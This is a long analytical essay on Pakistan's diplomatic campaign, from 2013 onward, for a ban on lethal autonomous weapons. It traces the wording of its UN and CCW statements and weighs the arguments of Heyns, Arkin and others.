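# Pakistan's call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

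## What Pakistan said at the Human Rights Council in May 2013

On 30 May 2013 Mariam Aftab, speaking for Pakistan at the United Nations Human Rights Council in Geneva, said that states should consider banning the use of lethal autonomous robotics, weapons that, once switched on, find and attack targets without further human involvement. It was the first time governments had debated such weapons in an international forum. Campaigners for a ban regard the speech as the first call for one by any state. Human Rights Watch (2020), in a survey of country positions, wrote that Pakistan "became the first nation to call for them to be prohibited". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) lists thirty states that have called for a ban, with the date of each call. Pakistan is first, almost a year before the next three.

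Pakistan's request was more cautious than its later reputation suggests. Aftab asked states to "consider" a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and did not mention a ban on building or testing them. Earlier in the same meeting, speaking for a bloc of 56 states, she had asked only whether a ban was necessary.

### The weapons and the institutions

The debate arose from Heyns (2013), *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, was then the UN's Special Rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the Council on unlawful killing. His report used the name lethal autonomous robotics, or LARs, for weapon systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". The US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch used much the same definition. Opponents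 call the weapons killer robots.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person still picks the target and fires, even if that person sits at a computer in another country. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". With a LAR, the human is "out of the loop" for each attack, although people still program the machine's goals and decide when to activate it. Heyns also described an intermediate arrangement, in which a human "on the loop" watches the machine and can override it. He doubted that the override would always be meaningful, because robots often work in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind a decision. In such cases, he counted the machine as a LAR in effect.

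He said that no fully autonomous lethal robot was in service in 2013, but that some weapons came close. Israel's Harpy could detect and destroy radar emitters after launch, and the US Navy's Phalanx system automatically tracked and engaged incoming missiles and aircraft. Human operators controlled Samsung's guard robots in the Korean demilitarized zone, but the robots also had an "automatic mode".

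The Human Rights Council, where Heyns presented this, is a body of 47 states that the General Assembly created in 2006 to address human rights violations and make recommendations on them, according to UNHCR's *UN Human Rights Council*. It does not write arms treaties. States do that under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties add protocols that each prohibit or restrict a particular kind of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Protocol IV, from 1995, bans the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause blindness. It is the usual example of a preemptive ban because the parties agreed on it before such lasers were in use.

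A moratorium is weaker than a ban because it is temporary. The moratoria under discussion in 2013 were also national, so each government would declare its own and could presumably lift it. Human Rights Watch (2013) regarded a US Defense Department directive of November 2012 as the first of these. The directive restricted fully autonomous weapons, but senior officials could waive it. Human Rights Watch welcomed the directive but doubted that it would last, since self-restraint is hard to sustain when other countries start to field the weapons.

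### Heyns's report: a pause, with the question of a ban left open

Much of Heyns's report concerned international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. He was most concerned about two of its rules, distinction and proportionality. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Heyns thought a robot would struggle to recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier, or to tell a fighter in plain clothes from a civilian carrying a large piece of metal. Proportionality seemed harder still, because lawyers explain it with notions such as common sense and good faith. He expected compliance to depend on the setting. A machine that only returned fire might comply with the law on a traditional battlefield when it would not in a city.

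He also worried about who would be held responsible for a robot's actions. A robot cannot stand trial, and programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians might each have a plausible reason to blame someone else.

Heyns also presented the arguments for LARs. Robots would not kill out of revenge, panic or spite, and they do not rape. A frightened soldier may shoot first at an unidentified figure, but a robot could move closer and hold its fire until attacked. It could also leave a digital trail for investigators. Heyns reported the view that rejecting the technology might amount to a failure to protect life, and he accepted that LARs could comply with the law under certain circumstances, especially when used alongside human soldiers.

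Heyns wrote that even if the machines obeyed the law and saved lives on average, one would still have to ask whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". He called this an overriding consideration, because if such killing is wrong in itself, no degree of technical competence can justify it. The question also applies to enemy soldiers, whom the rules on civilian protection do not cover. Heyns was clearly sympathetic to the case he set out for insisting on a human decision, but he did not demand a prohibition on that basis.

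Heyns recommended that the Council call on every state to declare a national moratorium on LARs. At a minimum, governments would stop testing and making the weapons, acquiring them or passing them to others, and deploying or using them, until states had agreed on an international framework. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights should convene a high-level panel of experts, in fields ranging from robotics to philosophy, to propose that framework and publish a report within a year. Meanwhile, anyone who wanted to deploy the weapons would bear the burden of proof. Heyns asked for "a collective pause worldwide" in his statement of 30 May, reproduced in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (Wittes, 2013).

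### Aftab's two statements

The best record of what followed is *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (Wareham, 2013). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that had launched in London in April 2013. She printed the statements word for word from the UN webcast and noted where delegates had departed from their written texts.

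Speaking for Pakistan, Aftab thanked Heyns and restated his two main recommendations. She agreed that the weapons had implications for human rights and humanitarian law as well as for disarmament. This point was in dispute that morning because several Western delegations wanted the subject out of the Council. Heyns had written that where one side runs no risk "it becomes a question" whether one can still talk about war. Aftab went further, saying that such a conflict "is no longer war but one-sided killing".

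Her other reasons were that LARs would carry the problems of drones to an extreme, that developing countries would suffer disproportionately, and that wars would become more frequent as they became cheaper. She therefore said there was "a need to move beyond national moratoria" and that the international community "should consider a ban on the use of lethal autonomous robotics". She cited Protocol IV as a precedent, said that the risks were "similar in nature", and asked for "the same kind of restrictions". She ended by pointing to drones, arguing that restricting a technology's use is almost impossible once states have developed and operationalised it, so the restrictions had to come "at the earliest possible stage" of development.

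That ending fits awkwardly with the request. A ban on use, read literally, would leave a government free to design, test, manufacture and stockpile LARs, which would seem to bring about the situation Aftab was warning about. Heyns's moratoria would have covered testing and production. Pakistan's request therefore covered fewer activities than his, but it went further in another respect, because a treaty would bind states internationally and would not lapse once a framework was in place. Aftab may have been following her precedent, Protocol IV, which she also described as a rule about use.

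Aftab had already spoken once, for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), drawing on the same passages of Heyns's report. She said that removing one side from danger "fundamentally changes the nature of war", and that the difficulty of fixing legal responsibility made matters worse. The OIC agreed that action was urgent. Without taking a position on the remedy, it asked Heyns whether national moratoria would be sufficient or whether an international process was needed "with a view to ban the use" of the weapons. A few speakers later, Aftab spoke for Pakistan and in effect answered that question.

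The OIC's 56 members did not call for a ban on 30 May 2013, and the question that a Pakistani diplomat read out on their behalf is not enough to count them as supporters of Pakistan's position. Heyns does not appear to have answered the OIC directly. In his closing remarks, as UN Geneva summarised them, he spoke of shared concern and of further work by both the disarmament and the human rights communities.

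### How the wording changed in the retelling

Wareham noticed that Aftab left out one phrase from Pakistan's written text, which described developing countries as ones "who may not have access to this technology". In the speech, Aftab based the complaint on these countries having borne the brunt of wars since the end of the Cold War. The omitted phrase would have added a complaint about unequal access to a weapon, which is a more awkward argument for a state that wants nobody to use it. Wareham gave no reason for the omission. Aftab may have cut the phrase to save time, as speakers had three minutes at most.

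Other accounts reported a stronger request. The news agency AFP, in The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* (2013), quoted Aftab as saying that states "should consider a complete ban on LARs". This version adds "complete", which is not in the transcript, and omits "on the use of". AFP also quoted her as saying that once such weapons are in use "it is impossible to stop them", where the transcript has the milder "almost impossible to restrict their use". UN Geneva's summary went further, omitting "consider" and reporting that Pakistan recommended that the international community prohibit the weapons.

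These discrepancies are small, and neither the UN Geneva summary nor the AFP report misrepresents the direction of the speech. But the transcript is the better source because Wareham worked from the recording. UN Geneva marked its summary as unofficial, and the AFP reporter, filing the same day, had good reason to compress. Anyone who relies on AFP will think that Pakistan proposed outlawing the weapons altogether in 2013, which it did not quite do.

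### The other positions in the room

Sierra Leone and Cuba took the positions closest to Pakistan's. Yvette Stevens of Sierra Leone fully endorsed Heyns's proposed moratorium and the expert panel. Cuba's delegate, Vilma Thomas Ramirez, supported a moratorium until an international conference could set laws for the weapons' use. She seems to have decided on this late, because Cuba's written text did not mention it. Algeria mentioned the moratorium and asked Heyns what further measures might regulate the weapons' use.

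The United Kingdom opposed a ban. Its delegate, Chris Lomax, said that existing international law was "sufficient to regulate the use of such systems" and that Britain had no plans to call for or support a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) described Britain as the only state to oppose a moratorium or a ban, and *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by Article 36, a British member of the coalition, gave a similar account. In the transcript, Lomax rejects a ban but does not mention a moratorium, although a government satisfied with existing law probably would not have wanted one. Wareham's fuller report two months later mentioned only British opposition to a ban.

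Several governments were more concerned with where to hold the discussion. The European Union's representative said that the issue did not sit "squarely within the work of this council" and belonged in arms control forums. Stephen Townley of the United States agreed that the weapons might raise important legal, policy and ethical issues, but thought these went beyond the Council's core expertise. He wanted a forum centred on humanitarian law that included states already putting autonomous functions into their weapons or considering it. Townley also thought that some existing systems already met Heyns's basic definition. The United States had operated the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot missile defences for decades, and both could work in a "human-supervised autonomous mode". If he was right, a ban using Heyns's definition could have covered weapons that the American armed forces relied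 on.

France and Brazil both named the CCW as the forum they had in mind. France said that it neither possessed nor intended to acquire robotic weapons able to fire independently, and it doubted the need for a separate human rights panel. Brazil supported the panel and thought the CCW a suitable place to discuss a future regime on use. Pakistan had cited the CCW protocol banning blinding lasers as its model but had not proposed that the CCW take up the question. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which spoke at the end of the states' debate, also cited the laser ban, offering it as proof that governments can act before a weapon has fully emerged.

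Most of the remaining speakers asked for study, transparency or regulation. China said international exploration of the issue was at "a very preliminary stage". Germany wanted states to include unmanned systems in their reports to the UN's arms register. Morocco spoke of a code of conduct and a balance between legitimate military needs and the right to life. Russia made no proposal, but it asked Heyns two questions and warned that such machines could undermine the international legal order.

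### Was Pakistan the first?

One piece of evidence against the claim comes from UN Geneva, which wrote in the opening summary of its press release that "several delegations" had recommended a ban on the weapons before restricting them became too difficult. If that were accurate, Pakistan would have been one of several states calling for a ban that morning, and first only because of its place on the speakers' list.

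Wareham's transcript does not support this. It contains nineteen national statements and three on behalf of groups, and apart from Aftab, the only state delegate who spoke of banning LARs was Lomax, who opposed it. Egypt was among the next states to call for a ban, in May 2014, but in 2013 its delegate called the report "an eye-opener", raised the danger of terrorists acquiring the weapons, and concluded that the adequacy of existing law required "further study and consideration". Mexico said that highly lethal arms "must be limited", but did not call for a prohibition. Iran supported careful consideration of Heyns's recommendations and devoted most of its time to American drone strikes.

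UN Geneva's account of the individual speeches supports the same conclusion, since Pakistan is the only state to which it attributes a recommendation to prohibit. The plural in the summary probably came from the non-governmental organisations. The International Association of Democratic Lawyers told the Council that national moratoria were not enough and that states must ban the development, production and use of LARs. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, through the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, also asked for a comprehensive ban, with Heyns's moratorium as a first step. Both requests were broader than Pakistan's. Aftab's two appearances may also have been counted separately.

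Human Rights Watch and Article 36 belonged to the Campaign, so the three are not independent sources. The coalition was young and had good reason to want a state on its side. Pakistani diplomats had attended a Human Rights Watch briefing on the subject in April and the Campaign's event two days before the debate. Still, anyone can check the coalition's claim against the speeches it printed, and AFP, which had no stake in the matter, also singled out Pakistan as wanting to go beyond a moratorium. The claim holds for multilateral forums. The Campaign tracks only those, so its list would not include an earlier remark in a national parliament.

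Aftab's statement can fairly be read as support for a prohibition, though only on use. Diplomats often say "consider" to avoid committing themselves, so "should consider a ban" would be weak evidence on its own. But Aftab went on to say that the risks warranted the same kind of restrictions as blinding lasers, and that it was necessary to impose them early. The Campaign's list has an asterisk beside China because China later supported a ban on use while expressly leaving out development and production. Pakistan has no asterisk, and it had made no such exclusion. Its position was no longer ambiguous by October 2014, when The Express Tribune's *Terminators coming* (2014) reported that Ambassador Zamir Akram was calling for a preemptive ban on the development of the weapons.

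## The reasons Pakistan gave for a ban

Mariam Aftab gave four reasons for a ban in May 2013, taking most of the reasoning from Heyns's report. A year later, at the CCW, Pakistan set out a longer list. By 2023 it was writing less about why it is wrong to let machines kill and more about how such weapons might start or widen a war between rivals. Some of these reasons, if sound, count against every weapon that chooses its own human targets, while others justify only limits on how states build and use such weapons.

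### One-sided killing and cheaper wars

Aftab's remark about "one-sided killing" assumes that in a war, by definition, fighters on both sides accept some danger. On this view, a state that sends robots in place of soldiers risks only money, so it is killing rather than waging war. She did not state the conclusion that states should therefore not do this. The argument came from Heyns, who cited the legal scholar Paul Kahn for the view that war requires some mutual risk.

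Drones and long-range missiles also keep their users out of danger, so the argument does not seem to single out autonomy. Critics had told Heyns that his reasoning would also oblige states to give up high-altitude bombing and any other technology that made war less deadly. He answered that reducing the risk to soldiers is different in kind from removing it. But a drone pilot in another country is already about as safe as a commander who launches a robot. Heyns partly conceded this when he wrote that LARs take the problems of drones "to their factual and legal extreme", which makes the difference one of degree.

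He also expected an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at to attack the civilians of the state that sent the robots, so that state would lose lives as well as money. The argument does not apply when two states send robots against each other, or when a ship's gun shoots down a missile. It supports restrictions on attacking people who cannot strike back, whatever the weapon. Pakistan did not apply it that broadly. In a First Committee statement in autumn 2016, Pakistan called for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons but asked only for "international regulations and control" of armed drones.

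Aftab's claim that wars would be more frequent if they were easier to wage also came from Heyns. He reasoned that people hold back from war because they do not want to die, lose relatives or kill, and that robots remove much of this reluctance on the side that owns them. The public then loses interest, the government comes to treat force as a financial or diplomatic matter, and war stops being a last resort. Supporters of unmanned weapons often compare using them with sending troops, but Heyns replied that where the public would not support an invasion, the alternative may be to use no force at all.

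Whether robots would save lives therefore depends on the number of wars as well as the deaths in each. If robots halved the deaths in an average war but wars became three times as common, total deaths would rise by half. But neither Heyns nor Aftab estimated how far the threshold for going to war would fall, and body armour and battlefield medicine also make war less deadly for the side that has them. Cheap defences might even discourage an attack. The argument is thus a better reason for limiting offensive weapons than for banning all autonomous ones.

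India, Pakistan's main rival, shared the worry but asked for stronger controls and more discussion rather than a ban. According to the United Nations record of 22 October 2014, India's delegate did not want states to use lethal force "just because it affords the prospects of fewer casualties to one side".

### Developing countries

Pakistan argued that developing countries had borne the brunt of recent wars and would also suffer most from LARs. This argument was largely its own. Heyns came closest to it when discussing states without LARs. He objected to phrases such as "riskless war" because they imply that only the lives of those who have the technology count, and he expected robots to shift the danger onto the other side's fighters and civilians.

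Where wars happen does not show whether robots would make them worse. If the machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, the countries with the most wars would gain the most. Some of them might want the weapons for their own defence, and Heyns doubted that the first owners would keep their lead for long. The line Aftab cut from her speech, about countries without access to the technology, does not specifically support a ban either, because sharing the weapons would answer that complaint as well as banning them would. The argument does support a rule that binds everyone equally, since a treaty that let existing owners keep their robots and stopped everybody else would do little for the countries Aftab had in mind.

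### The lesson of drones

Aftab used drones to argue for acting early, because she thought it almost impossible to restrict a weapon already in use. Heyns had already made the argument more generally. He wrote that aeroplanes and drones both entered military service for surveillance only, and that governments dropped their early intentions once arming them offered an advantage. He cited David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, which is known for the dilemma that regulators know too little about a technology's risks to write good rules before it exists, while its users have too much at stake to accept rules afterwards.

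Pakistan had particular reason to choose drones as its example, because the United States had been using them since 2004 to fire missiles at suspected militants in Pakistan's north-western tribal areas. In the same debate, the International Association of Democratic Lawyers told the Human Rights Council that the strikes had killed about 3,000 people in Pakistan, many of them civilians. The association was arguing for a ban and gives no source for the number in Wareham's transcript, so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude.

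Pakistan publicly condemned the strikes. In its 2016 statement, it said that using armed drones, especially against civilians, violated international law and state sovereignty. It also cited opposition to "signature strikes", in which the attacker targets people for their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are. In private the government seems to have been more accommodating. Pervez Musharraf, president until 2008, told CNN in April 2013 that his government had approved a few strikes. In October 2013 the Washington Post, citing CIA documents and Pakistani diplomatic memos, reported that senior Pakistani officials had secretly endorsed the programme for years.

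If those reports are right, Pakistan's experience is weaker evidence for Aftab's argument, because a government that privately agreed to some strikes has not fully tested whether it could stop them.

The link between the strikes and Pakistan's call for a ban is also an inference, though a reasonable one. Aftab referred to "the experience with drones" but did not mention the United States or Pakistani deaths. Ambassador Zamir Akram linked the two subjects more closely in October 2014, when he asked the First Committee for norms on armed drones and other new weapons. "Technology must follow the law and not the other way around," he said, according to The Express Tribune (2014).

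Britain's delegate told the Council in 2013 that drones "involve human agency in selecting and engaging targets", and that different considerations might therefore apply to them. The American delegate said that human operators controlled the weapons on US unmanned aircraft at all times, according to Wareham's transcript. These are good replies to anyone who treats drones and LARs as the same weapon. They are weaker against Aftab's point about timing, because drones can show how hard it is to take a weapon away from its owners whether or not a human aims it.

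Landmines and cluster munitions fit her argument less well. States banned both by treaty after decades of use, as the UN disarmament office reminded the Council that day. The United States, which had not joined the mine treaty, also undertook not to use anti-personnel mines beyond the Korean peninsula, according to the United Nations record for October 2014. "Almost impossible" was therefore an exaggeration, although the treaties came too late for many of the victims.

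Collingridge's dilemma also gives opponents of an early ban an argument, since acting early means acting in ignorance. At the CCW's first meeting on these weapons, in May 2014, Spain thought that even a moratorium was premature until states had defined its scope. The Czech Republic rejected the comparison with blinding lasers and asked whether states knew what they wanted to ban. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) summarises both statements. The drone argument is a reason to act soon, but it doesn't establish what states should do. Heyns used much the same reasoning to ask for a pause.

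### What Pakistan added at the CCW in May 2014

On 13 May, the first day of that meeting, Pakistan called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) the "next revolution in military development" after gunpowder and nuclear weapons, according to Wareham's summary. Heyns had taken the comparison from Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*, adding that robots would change who fights as well as the weapons they use. The comparison may persuade governments to pay attention, but it is a poor argument for prohibition, since armies kept gunpowder and several states, including Pakistan, keep nuclear weapons.

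Pakistan's ethical argument was more serious. Pakistan argued that killing a person is a moral decision, and that nobody should leave it to a machine, which has neither morality nor intuition. Heyns had made much the same argument, adding that whoever decides to use lethal force should bear the moral burden of each life lost.

United States delegates replied that machines do not make decisions. They said that people set the criteria, the machine compares them with what its sensors detect, and people remain responsible for when and where they deploy it. This describes the engineering fairly but does not answer the moral objection, because someone who set the criteria weeks earlier has never thought about the particular person whom the machine kills. If Pakistan was right, the objection applies to every weapon that kills people without a human decision, however accurate it is, but not obviously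 to a system that attacks only incoming missiles.

Pakistan also said no one could program the weapons to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). This went further than Heyns, who thought they might comply in some circumstances. Several lawyers at the meeting disagreed with Pakistan. Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva assumed that computers would one day be able to tell civilians from combatants. Britain suggested that a system might be lawful if no civilians were present and humans oversaw it closely.

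Pakistan made a different argument when it responded to the legal panel the next day. According to Wareham, it said that LAWS were "not an ordinary weapon used by humans" but "a killing machine", and that applying the existing principles to them was "highly debatable". The earlier claim about programming supports a ban only on weapons that cannot comply with those principles, and only for as long as they cannot, which better engineering might change. The later reply could support a wider ban, because a legal test written for human fighters might never suit a machine, but Pakistan did not develop the argument.

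Matthew Waxman, a Columbia University law professor who had served in the George W. Bush administration, told the meeting that a ban was unnecessary and inappropriate. He wrote afterwards, in an email quoted by the Arms Control Association, that many states recognised existing law as "a robust framework" for new weapons. He wanted states to share their methods for the legal reviews that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires when they develop or acquire a weapon. Pakistan answered on the last day that such reviews are unilateral and the problem needed a multilateral solution. This was one of its better replies because, as Heyns had noted, a review depends on the good faith of the state that conducts it, and nobody can oblige that state to disclose the result.

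The phrase "accountability vacuum" goes back to Heyns's worry about who would answer for a robot's actions. He concluded that if a weapon makes responsibility impossible, its use should be considered unlawful. But he did not think the vacuum was inevitable, and he listed ways to fill it. States could name a responsible person before deployment, require the machine to record its actions, divide responsibility among several people, or change the rules on what commanders must answer for. Pakistan later wrote that the humans in control of a weapon remain accountable for the consequences. The argument therefore supports rules on responsibility, and a ban only if those rules fail.

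Last, Pakistan warned of an "unchecked robots arms race". In such a race, each state builds the weapons because it fears that others will, and all end up poorer and no safer. Restraint by a few states does not solve that problem. Heyns pointed out that the same robotic platforms serve civilian and military purposes, which would make any agreement harder to police. The risk of an arms race is a reason to bind the states most able to build the weapons, but it does not settle how many kinds of weapon the agreement should cover.

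Pakistan soon summed up these objections by saying that LAWS would be "illegal, unethical, inhumane and unaccountable" as well as destabilising. UN Geneva (2014) recorded this wording at the Conference on Disarmament that same month, and Aaj News' *Pakistan calls for ban on autonomous weapons* (2014) reported that Akram repeated it in New York in October.

### Ronald Arkin's case for robots

On the afternoon of Pakistan's statement, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued nearly the opposite. He called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain". He said robots could be faster and smarter and, if people developed and deployed them properly, could save civilian lives and "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". Heyns had described Arkin's proposal to build an "ethical governor" into military robots to make them comply with the law.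 Heyns also said that if robots complied with the law better than soldiers did, states might have a duty to use them, just as some human rights groups say that armies should use precision bombs where they have them.

According to Wareham, Arkin said that no one should field the weapons unless they could comply with IHL, and he supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and established whether the humanitarian benefits were real. He opposed a ban as premature. His position on what to do next was fairly close to Heyns's.

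Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a campaigner for a ban, replied that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell civilians from combatants. He said judging proportionality required an experienced commander, because no formula weighs military advantage against civilian lives. He also warned that nobody could know how rival machines would behave when they met. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, asked when the arms industry had ever made a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. Heather Roff of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control answered the frequent remark that robots do not rape by saying that rape in war is often state policy, so removing the soldier's emotions would not necessarily prevent it.

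Sharkey's point about recognising civilians was a judgement about the technology of 2014, so it loses force as machines improve. Pakistan's claim that LAWS could not be programmed to obey the law has the same weakness. Arkin's case is strongest against these two claims and the argument about developing countries. It is much weaker against the ethical objection, because a machine would still be doing the killing even if it made fewer mistakes. It also doesn't answer the worry that LAWS would make war easier to wage. A government might be more willing to use a weapon with a reputation for sparing civilians, and more frequent attacks could cancel out the reduction in civilian deaths per attack.

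By October 2025, the opposing case was less about ethics. Pakistan told the First Committee that month that some states emphasised AI's operational advantages under "the allure of speed, precision, and dominance". It did not dispute the speed or precision, but argued that AI-enabled weapons, particularly without meaningful human control, raise nuclear risks, make accidents and miscalculation more likely, lower the threshold for force and leave less time for decisions. On this view, a more capable weapon could be more dangerous, partly because it is faster.

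### Risk and rivalry in the 2023 paper

That reasoning was already prominent in Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), a working paper for the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. Pakistan described LAWS as "a capability category", meaning any weapon with autonomy in selecting and engaging targets. It argued that machine learning worsened the known problems of biased data and unpredictable behaviour, because the system works from patterns in its training data and its makers may not be able to foresee what it will do. It added that greater speed in combat reduced predictability further, and that states might combine these weapons with others, such as cyber weapons.

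Pakistan also argued in the paper that, in war between states, miscalculation becomes more likely, the threshold for war drops and conflicts escalate because the user of LAWS loses few or no soldiers. It said possession of LAWS could also encourage "destabilizing notions of pre-emptive strikes". Pakistan did not explain how, but a government that expects fast enemy weapons to cripple its forces within minutes has a reason to attack first, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even sooner. If machines on both sides also respond to each other faster than people can intervene, a false alarm could become an exchange of fire. Pakistan foresaw "a spiral of reprisals" in a crisis.

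It named no country, though the description fits a state with a nuclear-armed neighbour and a long-disputed border. The concern dated back to at least May 2014, when, according to Wareham, a Pakistani delegate asked whether possessing autonomous weapons would justify keeping nuclear capabilities. By 2023, Pakistan was discussing such dangers at greater length and in more detail.

Pakistan still warned of anonymous operations and targeted killings on another state's territory, which recalls its complaints about drones. It added that a state under such attack might retaliate on other fronts. It also said governments would be tempted to offset an enemy's advantage by asymmetric means, which would weaken respect for international humanitarian law.

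These risks are plausible, but Pakistan supplied no incidents, simulations or estimates to show how likely they were. Most of them also support limits rather than a ban. A state can test for biased data, refuse weapons whose behaviour it cannot predict, confine a system to a set place and time, and make sure a person can stop it. Machine speed is useful in defending against incoming missiles, where a slow human response could be disastrous. The risk of escalation is a stronger reason to ban weapons that could start a war by themselves than to ban all autonomy.

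One argument in the 2023 paper still supports an outright ban, at least on weapons outside human control. Pakistan wrote that IHL has humans at its centre and relies on human agency, and that machines cannot replace human judgement "regardless of their sophistication". On this view, a weapon that selects and attacks targets outside human control is unlawful however well it performs. Waxman had denied in 2014 that compliance with the law inherently requires human judgement. If he is right, Pakistan's conclusion does not follow from existing law, and states would have to write the requirement into a new treaty. Pakistan wanted a treaty in any case, and its proposal would prohibit weapons without human control over the decision to use force and regulate the rest.

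Pakistan ends the paper by warning that, if the talks failed, states would be obliged "to defend themselves with the capabilities at their disposal". This reads as a prediction about other governments, but it would also justify Pakistan in doing the same.

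## The treaty Pakistan asked for and how its terms changed

In May 2013 Pakistan wanted states to consider a ban on using autonomous weapons. By October 2014 it wanted a ban on developing them as well. Five years later it was asking for "prohibitions and regulations", which would outlaw some autonomous weapons and set conditions for the rest. In 2023 it set out what those rules should be.

### From a ban on use to a ban on development

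In May 2014 Pakistan took its demand for a ban to the CCW, which, unlike the Human Rights Council, could adopt one. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) listed Pakistan, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See as the states that explicitly called for a ban at that meeting. The chair's report included a preemptive ban among the possible ways forward.

In October 2014, Ambassador Zamir Akram told the First Committee that the "further development and use" of LAWS "must be pre-emptively banned", and that states already developing them "should place an immediate moratorium on their production and use", according to Aaj News. Mariam Aftab had argued for early restrictions in her 2013 speech but asked only for a ban on use. Adding development made Pakistan's request consistent with her argument.

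Akram's call for a moratorium was also new. In 2013 Pakistan had wanted to "move beyond" national moratoria, but Akram now wanted one alongside the ban. Christof Heyns had asked every state to adopt a moratorium, while Akram asked only states that were developing the weapons, so his version would have required nothing of a government without a programme.

His permanent ban also left out producing, stockpiling and selling the weapons, and his moratorium would have stopped production and use but not research. This was a short speech and should not be read as a draft treaty. A state that cannot develop a weapon will usually have nothing to produce, but one with a finished design could have argued that building it was not "further development".

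Pakistan repeated the demand at the First Committee on 24 October 2016 and 23 October 2017, according to the list of statements kept by its mission in Geneva. In 2016 it said it had "consistently called for a pre-emptive ban on their further development and use". It had done so since 2014, but not in its 2013 speech. In 2017 it used almost the same sentence, with "prohibition" in place of "ban". Both times it wanted the moratorium to cover only production. Pakistan also said in 2016 that LAWS would be unable to comply with international law, and in 2017 that they could not "fully" comply, though the added word is weak evidence of a change in policy.

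### When the wording changed

At the start of November 2018, Pakistan's delegate Husham Ahmed was still asking the First Committee for a moratorium on production, according to Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan calls for moratorium on production of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018). By November 2019 he was telling the same committee that Pakistan supported a legally binding instrument "stipulating appropriate prohibitions and regulations on LAWS", as reported in Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan calls for regulating killer robots that attack targets without human control*.

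Ahmed's wording was the Non-Aligned Movement's with the word "appropriate" added. The Movement, a group of about 125 states that includes Pakistan, had been calling since 2018 for an instrument "stipulating prohibitions and regulations" on LAWS, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020). Pakistan had aligned itself with the Movement's First Committee statements in 2016 and 2017, so in 2018 it probably supported the group's wording while still using its own, stronger wording when it spoke for itself.

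Pakistan's requests became vaguer in 2021. On 12 October it asked only that the coming CCW review conference set up a "robust, forward looking and comprehensive process" on LAWS. Six days later it called for "norms, rules and laws to control and regulate" new weapons technologies. Neither speech mentioned the ban Pakistan had earlier sought.

In October 2022, Ambassador Khalil Hashmi called for negotiations on an instrument "aimed at prohibiting" LAWS, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan pushes for talks for regulating autonomous weapons systems*. Hashmi's quoted words are milder. He complained that a handful of states opposed "legal norms, rules or regulations to govern the design, development and use" of the weapons. The agency may have added the word "prohibiting" itself, much as AFP added "complete" to its description of the ban in 2013.

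Pakistan's working paper of March 2023 again included explicit prohibitions. That October, Pakistan told the First Committee that a new CCW protocol would need to "clearly spell out prohibitions and regulations". In 2024 it submitted another paper, *Elements of an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024). In October 2025 Pakistan again asked for a protocol "containing prohibitions and regulations". But in a submission on military AI the same year, it mentioned only prohibitions and narrowed them to LAWS that operate without human control and LAWS that cannot comply with IHL.

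### How far the blinding-laser ban is a precedent

Aftab cited Protocol IV, the ban on blinding laser weapons, in 2013, and many delegates did the same at the CCW a year later. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) was a memorandum to those delegates.

Article 1 of Protocol IV forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not mention developing, producing or stockpiling them. Article 3 exempts blindness that is a side effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, for example against an enemy's optical equipment. Aftab was therefore right to describe the protocol as a ban on use, although she left out the ban on transfer.

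Protocol IV is a good precedent for acting early. In a later paper on the protocol's history, Human Rights Watch described blinding lasers as "on the cusp of full-scale production and deployment" when states banned them. That timing also makes Aftab's speech more coherent than it first appears. She wanted restrictions "at the earliest possible stage" of development, and Protocol IV restricted a weapon at that stage by forbidding its use in advance. She may have been talking about when states should adopt the rule rather than which activities it should cover.

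Her point about drones remains a problem for this reading. If it is almost impossible to restrict a weapon once a state has it, a treaty that lets states develop the weapon and relies on them not to use it is weak. This may not matter much for blinding lasers, because an army that may not use a weapon designed to blind people has little reason to pay for it. But software that finds and tracks targets is also useful for missile defence and for weapons that a person fires, so armies would go on developing it under a ban on use, and might need only a small change to remove the person. Pakistan's 2014 demand for a ban on development dealt with this problem but went further than its precedent, the ban on blinding lasers.

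The comparison is also difficult because a blinding laser has a single purpose, so Protocol IV could identify the weapon by what it was designed to do. LAWS, as Pakistan wrote in 2023, are a capability that many weapons might have. A treaty on them has to specify how much a person must decide, which is much harder to define.

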